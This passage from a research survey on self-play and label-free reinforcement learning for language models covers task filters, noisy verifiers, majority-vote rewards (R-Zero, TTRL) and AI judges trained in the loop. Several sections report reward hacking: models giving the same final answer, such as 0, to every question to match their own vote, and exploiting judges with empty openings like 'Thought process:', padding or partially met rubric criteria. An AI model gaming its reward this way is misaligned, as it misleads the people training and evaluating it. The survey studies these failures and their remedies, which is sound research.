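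A broader average, which included other kinds of problem, hid this collapse in the skill the model was practising. At 40 percent leakage the average was 0.329, slightly above its value of 0.313 at the start of training, and it fell below that value only at 70 percent. The gap gave an earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers, so a system that uses self-consistency because it has no checker would need at least a sample of tasks with known answers.

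The leakage rate is the share of failed programs that still enter the pool, so it can also understate how many of the solver's tasks are bad. If half of all proposals fail the check, 5 percent leakage makes about 5 percent of the pool bad. If 95 percent fail, the same leakage makes almost half of the pool bad. The share of bad tasks therefore depends on what the proposer writes, which changes during training.

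To test whether bad tasks do less harm once the model has learned the basics, the team trained a model with the strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to 5 percent leakage. The model kept pace with the strictly filtered run until step 400. At step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686.

This result is odd given the main experiment, where 5 percent leakage from the start left accuracy at 0.668. It seems unlikely that 150 clean steps made the model more fragile. Results may vary a lot between runs, and if so, the exact point at which leakage becomes harmful is uncertain.

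### Noisy checkers on fixed tasks

Mistakes in checking do much less damage when the tasks are fixed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems and, with a chosen probability, reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, so that passes became failures and vice versa. Without this noise, the model scored 0.890 late in training. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20 percent, was about two points lower at 30 percent, and dropped substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are rough, and the 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

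The update rule explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A.$$

At 30 percent noise, the average training update is 40 percent as strong as it would be without noise, but still points in the right direction. Reversing feedback on individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group, and it seemed to do more harm than reversing feedback for the whole group. At 10 percent noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, although only two runs tested individual reversals.

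Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general account based on Youden's index, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. For a checker that accepts or rejects answers, it is

$$J = \text{share of correct answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. One that accepts half of all answers regardless of correctness has $J = 0$, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative $J$. Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer then changes over time as

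$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor other than $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether errors become rarer or more common.

Rad and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10,239 coding problems. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows the averages of five runs after two passes through the training problems.

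| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and collapsed when it was slightly negative. The paper's title comes from its claim that noise with a positive $J$ affects only the rate of learning, not the eventual outcome. The experiment stopped too early to confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind.

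The two checkers with $J = 0.3$ also show why accepting wrong answers may be worse than rejecting correct ones. Suppose the model gets a question right 13 percent of the time. One checker rejects 70 percent of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so every answer it rewards is correct. The other accepts all correct answers and 70 percent of wrong ones, so only about 18 percent of the answers it rewards are correct. The formula gives a signal $J/\sigma$ of 1.55 for the first checker and 0.68 for the second.

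These studies used random errors. An AI judge can make the same mistake every time, which the model can learn to exploit. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results with the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked much higher, at 0.871, though they ran each judge only once.

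Studies also disagree about how much noise matters. Some earlier work found that Qwen models could improve at mathematics even from incorrect rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this and argues that noise hurts performance.

### Is self-play more fragile than Youden's index predicts?

Pu and colleagues applied Youden's index to their filter. The filter accepts every valid program and a share of invalid ones equal to the leakage rate, so 40 percent leakage gives $J = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Accuracy collapsed at that leakage rate even though the index was well above zero. They conclude that self-play needs a much better filter than the theory for fixed tasks suggests, because bad tasks influence the proposer, which then writes more of them.

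That feedback is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. Rad and colleagues' index describes how a checker treats answers, while Pu and colleagues' version describes how a filter treats tasks. In the leakage experiment, no outside checker judged the solver's answers. They were rewarded for agreement, which has a separate index.

On the question from the opening section, 12 of 16 attempts gave the same wrong answer, three gave other wrong answers and one was correct. An all-or-nothing majority reward accepts none of the correct answers and 12 of the 15 wrong ones, so $J = 0 - 0.8 = -0.8$. Rad and colleagues' theory for fixed tasks already predicts that training on this question will make the model worse, however good the filter is. If leakage increases the number of such questions, a collapse at 40 percent is consistent with that theory. A run with the same bad tasks and the same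 self-consistency reward, but no proposer in training, would show how much the self-play loop contributes to the collapse.

The fixed-task results also leave part of the Python collapse unexplained. Pu and colleagues argue that the grounded solvers failed because their rewards had become uninformative. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, however, accuracy stayed close to its starting value under an uninformative reward, while Pu and colleagues' solvers fell from 0.14 to below 0.01. The solvers must have learned something harmful from the ambiguous programs, such as a style of answer that occasionally matched broken programs and never matched normal ones.

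### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks affects stability more than the design of the reward does. Their Python results strongly support this within the settings they tried. Replacing the solver's grounded reward with self-consistency lowered accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.67 when the task filter was on, but no combination of rewards prevented collapse without it.

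The filter is itself a source of ground truth because it runs the program. Even when neither reward used the interpreter, the system had outside evidence that each task had a stable answer, though the solver apparently did not need to know what that answer was. Relying on the filter limits where the result applies, because no interpreter can confirm that a question about history or law has a single answer.

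In the small language, the reward did decide the outcome. Unfiltered solvers collapsed when rewarded for self-consistency but not when given a grounded reward. Pu and colleagues reply that the language acts as an implicit filter because its programs cannot give ambiguous results. That is reasonable, but it stretches the term "filter" to include any environment with definite answers.

They also tried only two rewards for each role and did not test Absolute Zero's safeguards for the proposer's reward. Withholding the reward for unsolved tasks might have reduced the number of ambiguous programs, but it would not have removed those with two equally likely outputs, because the solver gets them right half the time. A penalty for invalid programs would probably have helped more, but it depends on the same check as the filter, so the two are hard to separate in practice.

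The experiments cover one small model and two closely related tasks, with one reported result for each setting. Larger models may write fewer broken programs, which would make the filter less important, or they may write subtly broken ones that give the same output twice and still mislead the solver.

A strict filter also did not keep the model improving. With grounded rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly by practising stored tasks until about step 440, and then stagnated. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposals were usable. Pu and colleagues attribute this shortage mainly to tasks of unsuitable difficulty, not to invalid programs. Loosening the filter left the share of usable proposals flat up to 20 percent leakage. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

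### Tasks that pass the checks and teach little

A valid task may not be useful, as the theorems padded with "or" showed. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Tool-R0*, which trains models to use software tools. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call to one or more of them. The solver sees the request and the list, and must produce the call.

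Here the proposer supplies the answer, so the system can check only whether the task is internally consistent. The chosen tool must be on the list, the call must include all required details, and those details must appear in the request. The solver also rates how well the request and the call match. After training, the proposer writes 10,000 tasks. The system removes duplicates and tasks on which the solver's answers agree too little with the proposer's, and keeps 2,000 for training.

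The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of tool use from 24.9 to 47.8. Versions of the same model trained on existing collections of tasks scored between 43.6 and 46.1. Training the proposer was more important than in Absolute Zero, since leaving it untrained lowered the score by 6.2 points.

Acikgoz and colleagues found that using a single set of weights for both roles lowered performance by 17.4 points, more than any other change they tested. They believe the two roles pull shared weights in different directions. Pu and colleagues' system and Absolute Zero both share weights, so some of the damage in the unfiltered runs may have come from the proposer's training interfering with the solver's. A filter could reduce that interference but would not remove its cause.

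Acikgoz and colleagues also report that smaller models sometimes wrote tasks that passed the mechanical checks but gave the solver poor training. A hypothetical request to "call the weather tool with the city set to Paris" would pass every check, but the solver would only have to copy it. The checks could also accept a wrong answer. If a user asked to cancel flight 212 and keep flight 305, but the proposer's answer cancelled flight 305, it would pass because the tool exists, the call is complete and the number appears in the request.

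Comparing the proposer's answer with the solver's should catch many such mistakes. It is less likely to catch mistakes that both models make, which may happen because they start from the same base model. Acikgoz and colleagues say the bad tasks are infrequent, and rarer in stronger models, but acknowledge that their additional checks may miss subtle failures.

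## Majority vote as the reward

In Tool-R0, agreement between two models only screens the tasks. R-Zero relies on agreement much more heavily, because the solver's votes determine both the answer treated as correct and the proposer's reward.

### Why R-Zero's proposer seeks split votes

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. In the proposer's turn, the frozen solver answers each new question ten times. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward, before the deduction for repetitive wording, is

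$$R_P = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

The trained proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and stores each question's most common answer as its label. On its turn, the solver trains to match these labels.

If all ten answers agree, the proposer earns nothing. It earns 0.2 if nine agree and the full reward of 1 if five do. This keeps the questions challenging, but it conflicts with the need for correct labels. Questions with the most trustworthy votes earn the proposer the least, and the filter discards them. The proposer earns the most when half of the solver's answers contradict the label. If fewer than five answers agree, the label would be even less reliable, but the proposer also earns less.

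The proposer can also earn about the same reward whether or not the majority answer is reliable. Suppose the solver is right half the time on each of two questions. On the first, its mistakes are all different, so the correct answer nearly always wins the vote. On the second, it makes the same mistake every time it is wrong, so the wrong answer wins about half the time. The proposer earns about 0.75 on average for either question.

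Huang and colleagues point out that the filter removes many ambiguous questions, because these tend to produce scattered answers. Without the filter, a 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. But the filter depends on the same votes as the labels, so it can't catch a question on which the solver repeats one mistake in half of its attempts. The filter in coding self-play runs each program instead.

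Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy by checking them against GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The share of correct labels fell from 79 percent to 69 and then 63. The questions became harder, since the first-round solver scored 59 percent on the first set and 47 on the third. GPT-4o probably also makes more mistakes on harder questions, so the true decline in label accuracy is uncertain. Dineen and colleagues saw a similar decline in their longer runs.

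The table shows average mathematics scores after each round.

| Solver size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the larger models kept their gains for longer. Scores later declined, but every model was still well above its starting score after four rounds.

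A model can still learn when a third of its questions have wrong labels. When the label is correct, the solver's reward has a Youden's index of 1. Suppose that when the label is wrong, half of the solver's answers match it and 20 percent are correct. The solver is then rewarded for none of its correct answers and 0.5/0.8 of its wrong ones, which gives an index of −0.625. If 63 percent of the labels are correct, the average index is $0.63 \times 1 - 0.37 \times 0.625 \approx 0.40$, which is still positive. By this rough measure, label errors alone may not explain the drop in the fourth round. R-Zero's questions also become more repetitive during training, which could also contribute to the drop, and Huang and colleagues' scores do not separate this effect from that of label errors.

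### TTRL: voting without a proposer

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) applies the same reward to existing questions, so there is no proposer favoring questions that split the vote. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a test's questions, without the answers, and then measured its score on that test. At each step, the model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one becomes the label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the answers and rewards those that match the label. The labels come from the current model, so they can change at every step, whereas R-Zero fixes them for a whole round. If the questions came from users, an outsider could add harmful prompts.

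The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9, but its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7.

The AIME result is surprising because only 37 percent of the labels were correct at first. Zuo and colleagues attribute it partly to what they call a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it, so they correctly get no reward. The most common answer initially made up only 16.6 percent of the model's answers, and 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

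Mostly correct rewards can still push a model in the wrong direction. Suppose three of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, two are correct, and the other 11 each give a different wrong answer. The rewards are correct for 11 attempts. But under GRPO, the three matching wrong answers each get an advantage of +2.08, while every other answer, including the two correct ones, gets −0.48. Scattered mistakes make a wrong label less harmful, but they do not teach the model the right answer. The improvement has to come from questions with correct labels or from skills that carry over between questions.

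Voting also helped less on harder questions. Zuo and colleagues divided a mathematics test into five levels of difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent on the easiest level, but only from 22.3 to 39.2 on the hardest.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward on DAPO, a much larger collection of 17,398 competition problems. At first, the 7-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75 percent of the other model's final performance. Its accuracy then fell sharply while its reward jumped.

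After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote.

A model can do this without losing the ability to solve the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority voting. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. All its attempts ended in 0, so each earned the full reward.

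### The sharpening result

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, offer a mathematical explanation, starting with a single question. Training tries to increase the reward while keeping the model close to its current behavior, and a constant $\beta$ sets how much the second aim counts. If the reward $r$ stayed fixed and training ran to the optimum, it would multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale the results to add up to one. The most common answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so its share $p$ would become

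$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose a wrong answer has a share of 0.60 and the correct answer 0.30. With $\beta = 0.5$, each update takes the shares from the previous update and multiplies the most common answer's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

| | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After one full update | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
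| After two full updates | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Two updates nearly eliminate the correct answer. If the correct answer had started with the larger share, the same updates would have made the model almost always correct. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, so the wrong answer's shares in the table are upper limits.

He and colleagues conclude that the winner's share approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote throughout training and its share increases at every step. The first assumption is plausible when the model makes enough attempts that chance rarely changes the winner. The second is too weak to guarantee the result, because the share could increase in ever smaller steps and level off at, for example, 0.7. The rapid convergence in the example depends on full updates. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that a majority-vote reward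 drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

This process, called sharpening, explains the early improvement better than the collapse. If the majority answer to every question stayed the same, the model would end up with the accuracy of its initial votes. For TTRL on AIME 2024, that would be 37 percent, close to the 40.2 percent it reached. Accuracy could fall to nearly zero only if wrong answers replaced correct ones as the majority. On another test, AMC, one of Zuo and colleagues' models finished more than 20 points above its initial votes, which also could not happen if the majority answers stayed the same.

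The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some questions can change which answer wins the vote on others. Such training can spread a useful skill or a habit of answering 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework yet describes when majority-vote labels can be trusted, and this interaction between questions may be why.

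### Rise and fall in experiments

He et al. tested majority voting and four rewards based on a model's confidence in its own text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the DAPO problems. On three competition tests, the model trained with voting at first matched or beat one trained on the true answers. Its test scores then fell while its reward kept rising.

Performance also rose and then fell under the other rewards, but the model failed in different ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in a response, which favors short responses, so the model's answers became too brief. Two others rewarded low average uncertainty, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually under voting and the remaining confidence measure.

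Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse but almost never prevented it. With the most stable combination, the collapse came after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. The starting model made a larger difference. The table shows how reward accuracy (the share of rewards that matched those based on the true answers) changed when four models trained with voting.

| Starting model | Reward accuracy during training |
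|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, base version | Collapsed by step 40 |
| The same model after further training on worked examples | Collapsed later |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, base version | Near zero by step 200 |
| A Qwen model of the same size, trained on a stronger model's reasoning | Stayed above 0.8 |

The smaller Qwen base model lasted longer than the larger Llama one, so size does not determine the outcome. He et al. argue that the timing depends on how well a model's initial confidence matches its accuracy. Their tests show that the batch size and the number of attempts per question can shift the timing considerably, although they sometimes say engineering choices do not determine it.

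To see whether training corrected mistakes, the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The model was much less likely to collapse when it trained on a small collection of problems. The team trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. He and colleagues suggest that a model can adapt to a few problems through small, local changes. After training on 32 problems, it had moved only about half as far from the original model as after training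 on 512. Shafayat and colleagues add that once the model settles on an answer to each of a few problems, it has nothing more to learn from the reward. In a large collection, some problems remain unsettled, so the model has more to gain from giving the same answer to all of them.

The most surprising test used 32 problems on which the initial vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet the model improved on two separate competition tests. Part of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format. He and colleagues cite this as an earlier explanation for the initial rise under such rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies when votes can replace verification, also lists contamination (test material in the model's earlier training data) as a possible source of gains. It describes the question of when training without labels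 works as unsettled.

### Predicting which models will learn

He et al. also used the collapse to predict how much a model would improve with ordinary training on true answers. For seven models, they measured the "Model Collapse Step", the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Models that collapsed later usually improved more with ordinary training. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than the gap between a model's success rate with one attempt and with 256.

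Settings that speed up the collapse leave the order of the models largely unchanged, so the test takes little compute. Testing all seven models took about 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the full training runs.

Two problems weaken the case for this measure. He and colleagues say it needs no true answers, but it depends on reward accuracy, which is calculated by comparing rewards with true answers. A team without true answers would need another sign of collapse, such as the same final answer appearing across many questions. The evidence is also thin. In the fast version, three of the seven models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. The correlation may therefore reflect the difference between these two groups more than the ranking within each.

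### Remedies that add no new information

Some remedies only keep the model from drifting too far, and the simplest is to stop training early enough. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers. The model's score on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as its scores on other tests, so it gave a good stopping point. The designer uses the true answers to choose which version of the model to keep, not to train it.

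Another remedy is to let the original model vote once and keep those labels throughout training. The model can then no longer raise its reward by always answering 0, because the labels don't change to match. In Shafayat and colleagues' test, training became much more stable and performance was similar to that of ordinary voting. However, the original model's mistakes stay in the labels. *Co-rewarding* describes a compromise in which a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the labels. The copy can improve along with the model, but it can also pick up the model's errors after a delay.

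Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the easiest third of the problems, which they chose by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. This considerably delayed the collapse. Over three passes through the easy problems, the model reached about the same level as one trained on the whole collection with true answers. R-Zero instead discards the questions with the strongest agreement and rewards its proposer for avoiding them.

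*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a similar restriction for TTRL. It accepts a winning answer as correct only when the vote meets a strict standard, and it marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. This should reduce errors from weak votes, but 12 identical mistakes in 16 attempts could still look like a strong consensus. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards every answer except the winner, although the correct answer may be a runner-up. Using the whole distribution of answers could keep that answer in consideration, but would not by itself show which runner-up is correct.

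### Remedies that bring in something new

The main version of Co-rewarding also collects votes on a reworded copy of each question, which the model may answer differently. He and colleagues give a formula for it in which an answer earns one point for matching the vote on the original and another for matching the vote on the copy. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts at the original give the same wrong answer and four are correct, but the correct answer wins on the copy. Every attempt at the original then earns one point, so GRPO makes no update and does not reinforce the error. If the wrong answer wins both votes, it earns two points and training reinforces it as before.

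*Co-rewarding* (2025) compared ordinary votes with votes across wordings on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of ordinary votes fell sharply during training, while the accuracy of votes across wordings stayed stable. This is good evidence that many of the errors depend on wording. But rewording adds no outside facts, so it cannot correct a misconception that persists across wordings.

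A second model can disagree for different reasons. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) adds disagreement between solvers to R-Zero's proposer reward. Three solvers each vote on a question. Two are copies of a Qwen model, one with more random sampling, and the third is a Llama model. The added term is 0 if their winning answers agree, 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all three differ. It has half the weight of the usual reward for a split vote.

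On three sets of competition problems, the solver averaged 45.69, compared with 44.35 for R-Zero after one round. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, its score fell from 89.99 to 89.39. The comparison may favor the new method, because its solver appears to have had an additional round of training. The test also used the new reward for only one round, so it can't show whether disagreement prevents a later decline.

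The reward may worsen R-Zero's original conflict. The proposer earns the most when three solvers give three different answers, at most one of which is right. During training, the average disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72. An average that high is possible only if all three answers differ on at least about a third of the questions. The solver still trained on majority-vote labels, so Selvendran and Zhang used the second model to find contested questions but not to correct their labels. Rejecting such questions, or sending them to an outside checker, would make better use of the disagreement.

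Human answers are more direct. In R-Few, Yu and colleagues add human-labelled questions to the training of both R-Zero's proposer and solver. The table shows how the average score on nine mathematics and general-reasoning tests changes with the number of human-labelled questions.

| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with about 2,300 human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
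| R-Few with about 11,600 human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Training on all 232,000 human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, the first 2,300 questions added 1.4 points to R-Zero's score, and the next 9,300 added another 1.6. The smaller model remained well behind full human supervision. Yu and colleagues say the method delays R-Zero's plateau. The true answers add information that voting lacks, but votes still label the invented questions, so errors in those labels can still build up.

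Documents can also supply answers. Yu and colleagues compare R-Few with SPICE, whose proposer writes questions from a large collection of texts and takes the answers from them. SPICE scored higher than R-Few with the smaller model, averaging 51.4, but lower with the larger one, averaging 55.4. SPICE's figures come from its own paper, and small differences may reflect the testing setup.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a software check to TTRL, so that a popular wrong answer can lose to a less common one that the tool supports. Without the check, the wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes from round toround. This remedy addresses the cause of a shared mistake more directly than the others, but only if the tool can test the claim that contains the mistake. For example, a calculator that checks only the arithmetic would miss the error in a solution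 that starts from the wrong equation.

Sometimes a model can check its own answers. To test this, He and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, judged their own solutions and learned from those judgments. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the models began to exploit their own checking, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The share of puzzles they actually solved kept rising.

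He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the same model writes and checks the solutions. The model must apply the rules of arithmetic to each solution, so agreement alone does not earn the reward. The reward's reliability still depends on how well the model follows instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking instructions, while a variant trained to follow instructions learned with both and solved more than 80 percent of the puzzles.

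## AI judges that are trained inside the loop

A Countdown solution can be checked with arithmetic. When a task has no such rule, such as writing a resignation email in the right tone, the reward usually comes from an AI judge. Motif's reward model and the Guide that rated invented theorems were both judges of this kind, and both stayed frozen during training.

A frozen judge becomes less useful once the solver learns its weaknesses or becomes more capable than it. Training the judge too could keep it useful, but a judge that learns from its own verdicts may reinforce its biases. J-Zero, a system from August 2026, tries to avoid both problems by training the judge on comparisons in which the ranking does not depend on the judge's verdicts.

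### How a frozen judge loses its value

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score for an answer as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The harm comes from biases that favor some answers over others. Suppose a plain answer has a quality of 0.7 and a padded one 0.5, but padding adds 0.3 to the score. The padded answer then wins by 0.8 to 0.7, and training reinforces the padding.

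*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the solver's answers shrank during a training run to fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept rewarding them even though it had a correct answer for comparison. On one set of questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" 67 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for GPT-4o and 0.5 percent for Claude 4. The team also trained a smaller judge on 20,000 similar openings labelled as wrong. This judge rejected almost all empty answers and still agreed closely with people on ordinary ones.

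More recent failures are subtler. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by three stronger judges. That share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

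A stronger judge does not fix an incomplete list of criteria. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, AI judges that used the list preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the criteria harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of them at each training step. A stronger judge that played no part in training scored an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to science questions. When training used all the criteria, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. Ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points, so the method slowed the exploitation but did not stop it.

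A judge can also become less useful even when the solver doesn't exploit it. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed judge's scores bunched together as the solver improved. GRPO provides no training signal when scores are identical and magnifies slight differences, so the solver may learn from noise.

### Models that judge their own answers

The judge can instead improve along with the solver. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model for both roles. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of scoring that matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new request and scored them out of five. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative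 to the rejected one. The updated model judged the next round of answers.

On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94 percent of the comparisons before it began learning from its own scores, 15.38 percent after one round and 20.44 percent after two. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

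*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such a judge makes mistakes. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer safely and used GPT-5 as the reference for both answers and verdicts. The model's verdicts initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8 percent of the time, and three rounds of training raised the share of good answers from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. When the team reversed some correct verdicts, lowering the initial agreement to 72.1 percent, answer quality fell by 13.3 points.

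To find out why, they repeated the training with a frozen copy of the judge. Both versions shared the same first update, which did little damage. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the solver, but by only 0.1 when it stayed frozen. When initial agreement was 17 percent, the further losses were 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. Most of the damage in the milder case therefore came from the feedback between judge and solver. This control covers one model and one task, and training turned harmful at a different point for a smaller Llama model.

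*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own output usually left its traits unchanged or weakened them. Traits did grow in some DPO runs where each cycle continued from the last model, but not when every cycle restarted from the original. Yuan and colleagues' method also continues from the last model. Restarting might therefore protect a judge too, although a trait in a model's writing is not the same as an error in its verdicts.

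### J-Zero's three stages

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) starts the proposer and solver as copies of one base model. The judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each round has three stages, and only one model learns in each.

The proposer trains first. It writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge's scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If $\bar r$ is the average score on a task and $d$ is R-Zero's deduction for repetitive wording, the proposer earns

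$$R_P = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 1 - \bar r - d) & \text{if the task has the right format} \\ -1 - d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A task with an average score of 0.3 and a deduction of 0.1 therefore earns 0.6.

In the second stage, the proposer writes a larger set of tasks, and the system keeps those on which the solver's scores vary most. The solver then trains on these tasks with GRPO, using the judge's scores as its reward. This selection matters because the proposer's reward favors impossible tasks, as in minimax training. If four answers all score 0.1, the proposer gets 0.9 before the deduction, but the scores don't vary, so the task is unlikely to be selected. If the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the proposer gets only 0.5, but the task is far more useful for training.

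In the third stage, the judge learns from equal numbers of two kinds of comparison:

- **Solver against proposer.** Both models answer the same task, and the system labels the solver's answer as better because only the solver has trained to answer tasks.
- **Assembled against direct.** The proposer splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The system labels this answer as better than the one the solver writes in a single attempt.

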